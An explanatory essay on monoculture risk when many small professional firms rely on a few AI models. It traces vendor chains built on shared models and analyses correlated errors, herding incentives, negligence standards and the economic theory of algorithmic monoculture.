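# Monoculture risk when many small professional firms depend on a few AI models

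## How small professional firms come to share a few AI models

Monoculture risk is the risk that many organisations fail in the same way, or at the same moment, because they all rely on the same thing. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a district's harvest if every farmer has planted the same variety of crop. In the professions, the shared thing is increasingly a foundation model, a large AI model that a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google trains once, at great cost, and that many products then reuse. A monoculture also exists when many decision-makers rely on different models that are very similar.

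Law, accountancy and medicine have had some protection against shared errors because small independent firms do much of the work. If a solicitor in one town misreads a statute, that solicitor's clients suffer, but a solicitor in the next town reads it separately and may well get it right. Their judgments were never fully independent, since members of a profession sit the same examinations and consult the same textbooks and databases, but each firm still had to apply that knowledge itself. If both solicitors use software that runs on the same model, they may both get the same wrong answer.

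### How fragmented the professions are

Most law firms in England and Wales are small. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Costs statement* (2026) gives 8,928 regulated law firms and 176,972 practising solicitors at 31 October 2025. The regulator's *Diversity in law firms' workforce*, based on a separate collection in summer 2025, covers more than 225,000 people in 8,876 firms. That is an average of about 25 people per firm, including support staff, and the largest firms, with more than 50 partners each, pull the average up.

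The number of law firms fell from 10,885 in July 2010 to a recent total of 8,987, according to Legal Futures' *Consolidation laid bare as number of law firms falls below 9,000*. Over the same period, the number of sole practitioners, solicitors who run a firm alone, fell from 4,030 to 1,367. Part of the drop reflects the growth of "fee-share" firms, in which solicitors work more or less as sole practitioners but share a back office. The register counts each of these as one firm, however many of its lawyers advise clients separately. Lawyers who share a back office may also share software, so many of them can end up using one product while their advice still looks like individual work.

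Accountancy is organised in a broadly similar way, with a few global networks and many smaller local practices. Medicine varies more from country to country. Independent practices provide most GP care in Britain, while hospital groups and other corporate owners employ a large share of doctors in the United States.

### How many small firms use AI

The research agency Thinks Insight & Strategy surveyed 138 firms with four or fewer partners and an annual turnover of £400,000 or less for the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Sole practitioners' and small firms' use of technology and innovation* (2025), and found that 14% used AI. In its summary of the research, the regulator reports that 12% had adopted generative AI, the kind that writes text.

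The 14% figure represents only about 19 of the 138 firms, so even if the sample were perfectly random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 20%. The share is very probably higher now, because the survey dates from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and 81% of the firms that had taken up generative AI had done so within the previous 12 months. According to the regulator, 30% of small firms and 60% of large ones were "exploring" generative AI in 2023, but a firm can explore a tool without ever using it on a client's case.

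Suppliers' figures suggest much faster growth, though they measure different things. Anthropic said in May 2026 that more than 20,000 legal professionals had signed up for its latest legal webinar, which shows interest but is weak evidence of use. Winston Weinberg, chief executive of the legal AI company Harvey, said that its products' monthly use of tokens, the fragments of words in which AI companies measure text, rose from 1 trillion in January 2026 to between 12 and 13 trillion in May. Over the same period, Harvey moved from chat to agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use far more tokens per task. The number of lawyers using its products may therefore have grown much less than token use, and the growth may not have come from small firms at all.

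A survey question about "using AI" can also miss part of the dependence. Office software that firms already have now includes AI features, and a sole practitioner who accepts a suggested paragraph in a word processor may not think of that as using AI.

### From the developer to the client

A model's output usually passes through a cloud host, an application vendor and a law firm before it reaches the client. The developer trains the model, and the cloud host runs it in data centres that may belong to the developer or to another company. The application vendor sells professionals a product built on a foundation model that the vendor usually does not own. The product adds instructions and often some legal documents to the lawyer's question, sends everything to the model and displays the answer under the vendor's brand. The lawyer checks the answer and puts it into a letter, a contract or a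 court filing, and the client receives advice on the firm's letterhead.

Contracts follow the same chain. The client contracts with the firm, the firm with the vendor, and the vendor with the developer or the host. A client may have no dealings with the company whose model drafted the advice, and often the firm has none either.

CoCounsel, an AI assistant from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, is one example. Joanna Goodman reported in the *Law Society Gazette* in mid-2026 that Thomson Reuters had rebuilt it on Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a software kit for building agents on Claude models, which differ in ability and price. According to a column by the law firm Steptoe, Thomson Reuters discloses that CoCounsel runs on Claude but does not name the model. The column says it is very unlikely to be Claude Fable 5, then the most capable Claude model on general sale, because that model cost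 $10 for every million tokens sent to it and $50 for every million it produced. This is an informed guess based on price, and CoCounsel's customers would have had little better information about which model they were using.

Harvey instead runs a mix of models and can send different pieces of work to different ones. According to Steptoe, the newest addition at the time was Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper member of the Claude family. A lawyer who knows which models Harvey uses may still not know which one produced a particular answer.

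Since 12 May 2026 Anthropic has also sold to lawyers more directly. That day it released more than 20 integrations with tools that law firms already use, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Even as hallucinations show up in legal filings*. They included 12 add-ons for particular kinds of legal work, from checking a company before a merger to drafting an employment handbook. Another integration put Claude inside Microsoft's Word, Outlook, Excel and PowerPoint. This one may matter most for small firms, since it needs no specialist legal product. Since the launch, Thomson Reuters has supplied Claude with primary law from Westlaw, its legal database, while also selling competing AI products.

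### Different brands, one model

The separate legal AI products Harvey, Legora, Solve Intelligence and Eve all use Anthropic's Claude, according to Lichtenberg. CoCounsel also uses it. These products depend on Claude to different degrees. Eve's chief executive, Jay Madheswaran, said that the "highest-stakes parts" of its system run on Anthropic's models, which suggests that other parts do not.

Suppose a four-partner firm buys CoCounsel for legal research and Legora for drafting. Having two vendors lets the office keep running if one goes bankrupt, but both products can send the firm's questions to models from one developer. The firm may reasonably believe that it has two separate suppliers, because the contracts, invoices and interfaces are different and nothing on screen has to reveal the shared developer. To find out, the partners would have to ask each vendor or follow the trade press,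 and even then they might learn only the model family, not the specific model.

A firm that builds its own tools may still depend on the same few AI models. Christopher Kercher, a partner at the American firm Quinn Emanuel, built the firm's litigation platform himself on Claude, with almost no programming experience. Freshfields, a large London firm, uses Claude in its proprietary software and is developing agents jointly with Anthropic. Goodman observed that firms mostly develop proprietary AI in partnership with general suppliers, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

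Two projects could widen the range of models in use. Thomson Reuters is developing its own language model, Thomson, which was being tested at Imperial College London in mid-2026. Harvey is working with research partners on models that law firms could own. However, Thomson may end up working alongside Claude in CoCounsel, which would reduce the dependence on Anthropic but not end it.

### Concentration risk and correlation risk

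Shared dependence creates two risks with different remedies. Concentration risk is the risk that one supplier's failure stops many firms at once. Correlation risk is the risk that running systems make the same mistake, even if they come from different suppliers.

In 2024, a faulty update to one company's cybersecurity software caused a global IT outage that disabled about 8.5 million devices. The organisations that owned them had little in common except the software. The outage didn't directly involve AI, but it is a clear case of concentration. AI services have since had stoppages too. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from all customers after an order from the US government.

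In a hypothetical case, a legislature shortens the deadline for a certain kind of appeal from 28 days to 21. Thousands of older web pages still give 28, and two developers have trained their models on largely the same pages. Two firms, using different products built on different developers' models, ask for the deadline, and both get the answer 28 days. Both systems are working normally, so nothing alerts the firms to the error, and their clients find out when the court rejects their appeals as late. Researchers measure this overlap as error correlation, which is 0 when two models' errors are independent and 1 when they are identical.

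Firms can face a high risk of making the same mistakes with little risk of losing access to their models all at once, or the reverse. If a thousand firms each ran a private copy of the same freely downloadable model on their own machines, they would share all its flaws, but no supplier could cut them all off. Firms that used twenty very different models through a single cloud host might rarely make the same mistake, but a fire at the host could make all the models unavailable.

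The distinction has gained currency through *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a report that Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published on 23 November 2026. Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, describes how researchers at the university interviewed 50 experts between July and September, 36 of them Zurich executives and 14 from outside. The joint team then sorted AI risks into four zones, according to how well people understand a risk and how widely its losses could spread:

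- limited losses that existing insurance can in principle cover;
- losses with an identifiable cause that can strike many companies at once;
- errors that are hard to understand, where liability or the path to the decision is unclear;
- systemic losses whose scale and causes hardly anyone could determine in advance.

An outage at a model's host would fit the second zone. The wrong appeal deadline is harder to classify because its cause is simple once someone finds it, but until then each missed deadline looks like one firm's carelessness. The Zurich team expects such patterns to surface through claims, complaints, regulatory action or lawsuits in organisations that seem unconnected. That could happen long after the first mistake.

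The report is limited as evidence because it records what experts think could go wrong, and most of those experts work at an insurer with a commercial interest in the subject. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that it does not measure how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost. The press notice, the University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026), says only that failures "could spread across multiple businesses and entire industries". The distinction between the two kinds of failure also predates the interviews. Zurich's *How to navigate a safe AI transformation* (2026), published in May before they began, already lists "correlated failures across similar AI systems" separately from concentration among a few providers. The report is useful mainly for its vocabulary and for showing that a large insurer takes the problem seriously.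 It does not establish how likely either kind of failure is among small law or accountancy firms.

### What small firms cannot do for themselves

Large organisations face these risks too, but they have more ways of responding. *The scrambled competitive map*, by Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession), cites reports that Kirkland & Ellis, the world's highest-grossing law firm, is spending around $500 million on AI that it will own outright. The project has 180 technologists, who are learning from how 250 of the firm's lawyers work. Its budget is roughly a thousand times the English survey's turnover limit for a small firm. Large banks also employ specialists to test models before anyone relies on them.

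A small firm buys a standard product, and even choosing one is hard. In the Solicitors Regulation Authority survey, 51% of firms had difficulty finding technology to suit their needs, and some of those interviewed described the market as a "wild west". Many turned to other solicitors for advice. After buying technology, 42% found it difficult to evaluate how they used it and what difference it made. These answers concern technology in general, including accounting software, but there is no reason to think that AI is easier to judge.

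Small firms struggle to evaluate AI products partly because they can't check enough answers to find rare errors. Suppose a product gives a seriously wrong answer once in every 1,000 questions. A firm must check about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing that error. A sole practitioner who thoroughly checks ten a day would need 300 working days, and by then the vendor may have changed the model. Three hundred practitioners could check that many in a day, but they would need to pool their findings, and separate firms have no routine way to do so. Vendors can test on a larger scale. Eve, for example, scores every model it considers on more than 24 measures specific to legal work, such as citation accuracy, and its customers depend on those tests and on Eve's account of them.

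Small firms also have little bargaining power. Some of those interviewed for the regulator had ended contracts early when subscription fees rose, and then struggled to find another provider at short notice. Unlike Freshfields, which can design a tool with Anthropic, a firm with two partners can only accept the vendor's standard terms or switch to another product, which may run on the same model.

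## Why separate firms choose the same model

A small firm that cannot test AI products thoroughly will usually buy the one that seems most accurate, costs least or comes recommended by other firms. Each firm can justify its own choice, but every firm that adopts a popular model makes errors across the profession slightly more alike, and individual firms have almost no reason to take that into account.

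Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a more accurate algorithm can leave firms worse off when they are choosing whom to hire. The effect resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road can lengthen everyone's journey because each driver takes the route that looks quickest and the extra congestion slows them all.

### Two firms hiring from one pool

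In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an outside vendor's ranking. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same list, whereas rankings by their own staff have independent errors. The firms hire in random order. The first hires the top candidate on its list, and the second hires the highest remaining candidate on its own list.

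Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0. Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates that it puts in the wrong order. Each wrongly ordered pair divides a private ranking's probability by 2 and the shared ranking's probability by 2.2. A private ranking then puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 60.2% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire depends on both firms' choices:

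| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own ranking** | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| **Firm uses the shared ranking** | 1.282 | 1.239 |

A firm gets a better hire on average by using the shared ranking, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore use it, and their hires have an average quality of 1.239, compared with 1.241 if both had kept their own rankings.

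The two firms lose out by sharing a list because a single mistake can make both miss the best candidate. This happens whenever the shared list ranks that candidate last, which is 12.4% of the time. With separate lists, both miss out only if both lists misrank the candidate, which happens 11.6% of the time even though each list is less accurate than the shared one.

The loss in this example is small, about 0.2%, and it occurs only if the shared ranking is slightly better than the private ones. If the shared ranking put the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time, the two firms would be better off sharing it. If it did so less than about 59.3% of the time, a firm whose rival used it would do better with its own private ranking.

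### The theorem and its proof

Kleinberg and Raghavan's general result requires two conditions. In these conditions, π₁ and π₂ are the true values of the candidates that a ranking π puts first and second, and E is the average over all possible rankings.

- **Preference for the first position:** E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0, where π and σ are independent rankings of equal accuracy. When two rankings disagree about who is best, the candidate that π puts first is still worth more, on average, than the one it puts second. A firm hiring second then does better with a fresh ranking than with the one its rival has just used.
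- **Preference for weaker competition:** E[top of π once σ's first choice has left] < E[top of π once τ's first choice has left], where σ is more accurate than τ, and π is as accurate as τ. A firm hiring second does better if the first firm chose badly, because better candidates remain.

Let *h* be the accuracy of the private rankings, *a* the accuracy of the shared one, and W the combined value of the two hires. If both conditions hold, then for every *h* there is some *a* > *h* at which each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever its rival does, but the combined value is lower when both firms use the shared ranking than when each uses its own (W(shared, shared) < W(own, own)).

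The proof starts with *a* equal to *h*. If its rival uses the shared ranking, a firm prefers its own, by the first condition. As *a* rises, the shared ranking approaches perfection, and eventually the firm would rather use it too. The averages change smoothly, so at some point in between the firm is exactly indifferent. Write F for the average value of the first firm's hire and S for the second firm's, naming the first firm's ranking first. At the point of indifference:

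F(shared) + S(shared, shared) = F(own) + S(shared, own)

The left side is W(shared, shared). If both firms used their own rankings, their combined value would be F(own) + S(own, own), which is higher because S(own, own) is greater than S(shared, own) by the second condition. If *a* then rises very slightly, each firm strictly prefers the shared ranking, but their combined value is still lower than with separate rankings.

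Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold for three candidates if the errors in their scores follow a bell curve. They can fail elsewhere. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case with 15 candidates in which the first condition does not hold, and in Plackett–Luce, another standard ranking model, sharing has no effect. The theorem therefore shows that a better tool can make a group worse off, but not that it usually does.

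### How large the loss can be

The losses are small in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. With three candidates of evenly spread values and bell-curve errors, the combined value can fall by about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 instead of 0.552.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example in which two firms' AI agents screen applicants by reading either CVs or cover letters. Half the applicants are highly productive, and together the firms hire half of all applicants. If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, 73% of each firm's hires are highly productive. If both read the same type of document, 69% are. The two types are equally informative, so using the same one brings no gain in accuracy to offset the loss.

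Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each firm chooses for itself which ranking of candidates to use, the firms together achieve at least half the value that the best possible set of choices would give them (a "price of anarchy" of at most 2). This holds for any number of firms and available rankings, provided that candidates' values are never negative and that, for any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to put the better one ahead as behind.

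The argument compares each firm's hire under the best arrangement with its hire when firms choose selfishly. If other firms have already hired candidates who account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the group still has at least half of that value. Otherwise, more than half is still available when each firm's turn comes, and firms could have obtained it by switching rankings. Since they chose not to switch, they must already be doing at least as well.

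On this evidence, Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture in such markets "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". A limit of 2 still allows a group to lose half of what it could have had, and they constructed a case where the loss comes arbitrarily close to half. But the loss does not keep growing as thousands of firms join.

That protection depends on the rankings being reasonable. If a tool can systematically place better candidates below worse ones, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. For milder bias, Kleinberg and colleagues give a limit of 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², where δ measures how far the tool may favour the wrong order. With δ at 0.2, the limit is about 2.6. This risk matters to firms if their hiring tool was trained on biased past decisions.

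Raghavan has since argued for a limited reading of the theorem. In the model, separate firms make independent errors, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that human recruiters share biases, such as overrating attractive applicants and underrating those with a foreign accent. If firms' own judgments already overlap, they lose less independence by sharing a tool. Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the damage, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared ranking overlooks.

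A firm may find it hard to differ from other firms using AI alone. Ballestero and colleagues asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as naming a city, and rewarded them for giving a different answer from another player. Pairs of people matched 4% of the time, and pairs of copies of the same model matched 27% of the time. Pairs of different models fell between the two. Telling a shared model to be original is therefore a weak substitute for separate information or judgment.

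### Which professional work fits the model

The theorem concerns scarce items, which only one firm can have. Trainee recruitment fits this description well, because once one firm hires a candidate, the other can't. So does litigation funding, in which investors pay for lawsuits in return for a share of any winnings. If two funders use the same model to rank cases, both will pursue the same ones, and both may miss a strong case that the model ranks too low. Law firms are in a similar position when they choose which no-win, no-fee cases to take.

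Most professional advice differs from the case in which Kleinberg and Raghavan described a loss of average quality, because different accountants can give the same right answer about a tax relief to different clients. Suppose 1,000 accountants each answer one such question, and each has a 2% chance of error without AI and a 1% chance with a shared model. The shared model reduces the expected number of errors from 20 to 10, however closely the errors coincide. In the extreme case, all 1,000 accountants are wrong together 1% of the time and right together the other 99%. That may be a serious problem for an insurer, but average quality still improves.

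Competition is less likely to restore variety among tax advisers than among recruiters. A recruiter gains by finding a candidate whom everyone else has missed. Tax advisers benefit from being right more often, not from differing from one another, so they have little reason to seek independent views for their own sake.

Some advice becomes less valuable when everyone gives it. If many financial advisers recommend the same small company's shares, their clients push up the price they all pay. A settlement tactic may also stop working once opposing lawyers recognise it.

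Individually sensible choices can also harm a group by limiting what it learns, and this applies to advice of every kind. Professionals learn which methods work partly because some of them try different ones. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picked the option with the better record so far. The group failed to identify the better option more often when everyone saw one common record than when it was split into smaller groups with their own records. With a common record, a few unlucky early results could put everyone off the better option, and nobody then had a reason to try it again.

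*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) describes a similar danger in medicine as "diagnostic monoculture". If an AI system consistently misdiagnoses a set of symptoms and doctors act on its answer, few patients receive the alternative treatment, so the system gets no data from which to learn that the alternative works better. The paper describes this as a possible future and gives no recorded case of it.

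### The safer defence in a negligence claim

Professionals also have to consider negligence claims, in which a court asks whether they met the standard of care. American courts long judged doctors mainly by custom, meaning what other doctors ordinarily did. A doctor who used the usual method had a strong defence, but took on extra legal risk by trying a new one that went wrong, even if it was better on average. Under such a rule, a tool that most colleagues use is the legally safer choice.

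Custom has since lost some of its legal force. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeal court found it negligent to send a tugboat to sea without a working radio, although tugboats did not customarily carry one. Courts were slower to apply that reasoning to doctors, but by 2009 almost half of US states judged them by reasonable care instead of majority practice. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) reports that the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence but do not bind courts, also moved away from strict reliance on custom in 2024. The institute's standard lets juries override customary practice in some cases.

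Froomkin and colleagues argue that the law will eventually push doctors towards AI, whether courts judge them by what is reasonable or by what is customary. Under a reasonableness standard, the pressure begins once an affordable system is demonstrably more accurate than doctors. Under a custom standard, the law slows adoption at first, then puts pressure on the remaining doctors once most of their specialty uses AI. Under either standard, a doctor who overrides a system with a better record than human doctors faces a serious legal risk if the patient is harmed.

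Legal pressure to use a tool can continue after the evidence for it weakens. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats would halve deaths during labour. Later research cast doubt on this, but courts kept holding doctors liable, and American hospitals use the monitors in about 85% of births. Courts have also largely stopped comparing doctors only with others in similar towns. Specialists are now mostly held to a national standard, so a cautious doctor in a small town has reason to follow the same practice as one in a large city.

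None of this requires every doctor to use the same AI system. A court could expect a radiologist to use a system of proven accuracy but accept any of several. American law also protects a doctor who follows a respectable minority view where experts disagree, but not one who merely refuses to modernise. In England, the Bolam test similarly protects a professional, in general, if a responsible body of colleagues would support their conduct. The law pushes firms towards one product only if that product clearly performs best or becomes so common that using another looks odd.

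The argument is also weaker outside medicine. Froomkin and colleagues note that doctors were almost the only professionals who could rely so heavily on custom. A lawyer who files a false citation cannot expect much help from other lawyers' use of the same software.

### Erring in company

Most mistakes never reach a court, but employers and clients still judge the people who make them. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who care about their reputations may ignore their own information and copy other managers' investment decisions, which economists call reputational herding.

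In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either able or not, and doesn't know which. Able managers receive useful information about the investment, while the others receive noise. Employers judge ability from the decisions and the results. Able managers tend to see the same evidence, so agreement looks like a sign of ability. If both managers invest and lose money, employers may conclude that nobody could have foreseen it. A manager who disagreed and was wrong doesn't have that excuse. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in lecture slides titled *Reputational Herding*, sums up the motive as "share the blame".

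Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able managers to receive overlapping information. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that it can happen without any overlap. Suppose an investment starts with a 60% chance of success, and each manager's private information is right 70% of the time. The first manager gets good news and invests. The second gets bad news, which cancels out the first manager's good news and returns the chance of success to 60%. Success is still more likely than failure, so the second manager invests too, to protect their reputation. But if success earns 1 and failure loses 2, the investment loses 0.2 on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2), so the client would have wanted the manager to stay out.

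A solicitor who reads a contract differently from a widely used AI tool faces a similar choice. A solicitor who follows the tool and is wrong has probably made the same mistake as many others, while one who departs from it and is wrong may be asked by the client why they did so. Financial regulation created a comparable incentive by writing credit ratings into its rules, which made it safer to rely on the same ratings as everyone else.

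The theory fits small firms imperfectly because it assumes managers watch each other decide, whereas small firms often don't know which AI model their competitors use. Clients may also never find out whether the advice they received was right. The theory explains why a careful professional might make the same choice as others, but it doesn't estimate how many do.

### Price, integration and the cost of leaving

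Froomkin and colleagues expect AI diagnosis to have high fixed costs and low running costs, although they call the estimate of running costs informed speculation. A developer pays to train the system once and can then serve each additional practice fairly cheaply. A developer with many customers can spread the training cost across them, which makes it hard for a smaller rival to match its price.

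Online delivery also removes the equipment cost that used to keep small practices on older methods. Early MRI scanners cost about $2 million plus $1 million for installation, so many practices could not afford their own. A practice can use an AI system by sending it data over the internet, so a rural doctor can adopt the same system as a large hospital at about the same time.

Firms are more likely to choose a common AI product when it is built into software they already use. A solicitor who drafts in Word can use an AI model inside it without moving documents or learning a new program. Once the firm has built its templates, instructions and checking routines around that model, switching takes a lot of work. Suppose it would take each member of a four-person firm 20 hours. The firm would spend all 80 hours, but much of the benefit of its using a less common model would go to others, such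 as an insurer that would face one fewer claim from the same fault. Even a firm that fully understood the risk of monoculture might therefore reasonably keep the same model.

### When one tool is simply better

Firms may also choose the same model because it is better than the others. Surgeons all wash their hands before operating, and medicine would not improve if some of them stopped. If a shared model makes far fewer errors than the alternatives, its accuracy can outweigh the loss of independence, as it does in the hiring example once the shared ranking is accurate enough. Hedden and Raghavan add that a monoculture can last in a competitive market only if its algorithm is accurate enough to stop newcomers from gaining a significant edge.

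This argument works best where buyers can recognise a better product. Small firms often can't, because each checks too few answers to find rare errors. Many solicitors ask other solicitors what to buy, which is sensible for each of them but makes popularity a poor measure of quality.

Ottaviani and Sørensen describe this second kind of copying as statistical herding, in which people follow earlier choices because they treat them as evidence. Suppose each firm runs a short trial of two products, and a trial identifies the better one 60% of the time. There is a 16% chance that the first two firms both choose the worse product. A third firm whose trial favours the better product sees two choices against its one result, so it buys the worse product too. Every later firm faces the same evidence and does the same. A thousand firms could end up with the worse product, even though pooling their trial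 results would almost certainly identify the better one.

A model's high market share doesn't show why firms chose it. If they chose it mainly for quality, they should switch when independent tests find a better product, at least where switching is easy. If they stay because their peers use it or because it would be the easiest choice to defend after a mistake, a better rival could remain small for years.

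## How a shared model makes firms err together

Firms that share a model may make no more mistakes on average than firms that don't, but their mistakes come in large batches with long gaps between them.

Suppose 1,000 small firms each answer the same tax question. Each firm asks an AI model, and a professional checks the answer. A model is wrong on 4% of such questions, and a professional who receives a wrong answer misses the mistake half the time. Each firm therefore gives wrong advice on 2% of questions (0.04 × 0.5), so on average 20 of the 1,000 firms give wrong advice.

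Suppose 1,000 firms each use a different model, and each model independently gets 2% of questions wrong. On average, 20 firms will be wrong on a given question, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. On almost every question, between 10 and 30 firms will be wrong.

If the firms all use one model, nobody gives wrong advice on the 96% of questions that the model gets right. On the other 4%, all 1,000 professionals receive the same wrong answer, and about 500 of them pass it on to clients. The average number who give wrong advice per question is still 20 (0.04 × 500), but the standard deviation rises to about 98. Nearly all of that variation comes from whether the model is wrong (500 × √(0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 98) rather than from which professionals notice the error.

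A single client faces a 2% risk either way, but the difference matters to anyone who deals with many firms at once, such as an insurer that covers hundreds of them or a tax office that receives their clients' returns. The difference would remain if only some of the firms faced the question. If 50 did, one would be wrong on average, but with a shared model the actual number would be either zero or about 25.

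### Correlation and the effective number

Error correlation, ρ, puts a number on this overlap. Let *q* be the share of questions that the model gets wrong, and *m* the share of its mistakes that a professional misses. One firm is wrong with probability *qm*. Two firms are both wrong only if the model is wrong and both professionals miss it, which has probability *qm*². If the firms were independent, the probability would be (*qm*)². The difference between the two, *qm*²(1 − *q*), is the covariance of the firms' errors. Dividing it by the variance of one firm's error, *qm*(1 − *qm*), gives the correlation:

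ρ = *m*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *qm*)

When *q* is 0.04 and *m* is 0.5, ρ is about 0.49. Any two of the firms are both wrong on 1% of questions, compared with 0.04% if their errors were independent.

The effective number is the number of fully independent firms that would give the same spread of average error as the correlated group. The average error rate of *N* independent firms has a variance of *v*/*N*, where *v* is the variance of one firm's error. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ, so:

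effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

The effective number for the 1,000 firms is about 2. It is 1.85 for ten such firms and only 2.04 for a million, because it can never exceed 1/ρ. It measures only how much the error rate varies from question to question, not the quality of the advice.

The average and ρ together also don't determine how bad the worst case is. Suppose that all 1,000 firms are wrong on about 1% of questions, and that on the rest each firm errs independently about 1% of the time. The average is again 20 wrong firms and ρ is again 0.49, but on the worst questions 1,000 firms are wrong instead of 500.

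Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 language models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Still, an estimate of how often all the models fail together may be too low if it relies only on correlations between pairs.

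### What human review changes

When professionals check the model's work carefully, firms make fewer errors on average and their errors are less correlated. In the table, the shared model's error rate stays at 4%, and only the share of its mistakes that professionals miss varies.

| Share of the model's mistakes that each professional misses | Wrong firms on average | Wrong firms when the model is wrong | Standard deviation | ρ | Effective number |
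|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 1,000 | 196 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 20 | 500 | 98 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 10 | 250 | 49 | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 4 | 100 | 20 | 0.10 | 10.3 |

Correlation falls because each professional's check adds some independent judgment to an answer that all the firms share.

A more accurate model makes firms err together less often, but it doesn't reduce how many err each time. If its error rate falls from 4% to 1% and professionals still miss half its mistakes, the average number of wrong firms per question drops from 20 to 5. But about 500 of the 1,000 firms are still wrong whenever the model is, and ρ rises slightly, to 0.50. Professionals may also stop checking a model that is nearly always right. If the model errs on 2% of questions and nobody checks, the average is back to 20, and all 1,000 firms are wrong whenever the model is.

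These figures assume that each professional has the same chance of catching every mistake, independently of the others. In practice, some wrong answers are obvious and others look right to almost everyone. Suppose professionals miss 10% of the obvious mistakes and 90% of the plausible ones, and the model makes equal numbers of each. They still miss half of its mistakes overall, but ρ rises from 0.49 to 0.82, and the effective number falls to 1.2. In the extreme case, where everyone catches all of the obvious mistakes and none of the plausible ones, all 1,000 firms are wrong together on 2% of questions, and ρ is 1.

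In general, if *m* is the average miss rate and *V* is its variance from one mistake to another, ρ = (*m*²(1 − *q*) + *V*) / (*m*(1 − *qm*)). A training course that taught every professional to catch the same mistakes could therefore lower the average number of errors but make the remaining ones more correlated.

There is some reason to expect people to miss the mistakes that models make. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on diagnostic errors by doctors and AI, says that a model trained largely on human medical writing may absorb the mental shortcuts that mislead doctors. But it also gives reasons the two might fail on different cases. Tired doctors make more errors, for example, while a model's accuracy can change with the order in which it receives the same clinical facts. Both can settle on a diagnosis too early, but not necessarily for the same patients. The paper concludes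 that hospitals have to measure how much the errors overlap on their own cases.

### Accuracy against independence

As in the earlier example of the accountants, a more accurate shared model can reduce the total number of errors, but that total then varies more from year to year. For example, all 1,000 firms might answer 250 unrelated questions in a year, with each firm wrong 3% of the time under the independent system and 2% under the shared one.

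The independent system produces about 7,500 wrong answers a year, spread almost evenly across questions at about 30 each. The shared system produces about 5,000, but they come from roughly ten questions, with about 500 firms wrong on each. The shared system's yearly total depends on how many such questions come up, and its standard deviation is about 1,550, compared with 85 for the independent system. Even so, the shared system has the higher total in only about 6% of years.

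The independent system could still be preferable if harm grows faster than the number of errors, for instance if 500 simultaneous claims would bankrupt an insurer that could pay 30 at a time. But a shared mistake is easier to find, because once one firm discovers it, the others can look for it in their own files, whereas 30 unrelated mistakes require 30 separate discoveries. This only helps if the first firm tells the others, and a firm facing a negligence claim may prefer to keep quiet.

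### How closely models' errors coincide

The example assumes that firms sharing a model all get the same wrong answer and that firms using different models err independently, but neither assumption is exactly true of real models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, of more than 350 models, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a leaderboard run by the company HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with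 13% by chance.

This measure shows whether two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, while ρ reflects how often they are wrong on the same questions. Two wrong models necessarily agree on a legal question with only two possible answers, such as whether a claim is out of time, but firms could all be wrong in different ways on a drafting question with many possible errors.

More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair. Having the same maker added only about 2 points. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so a firm that chose those two products for variety would have gained almost none.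 Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

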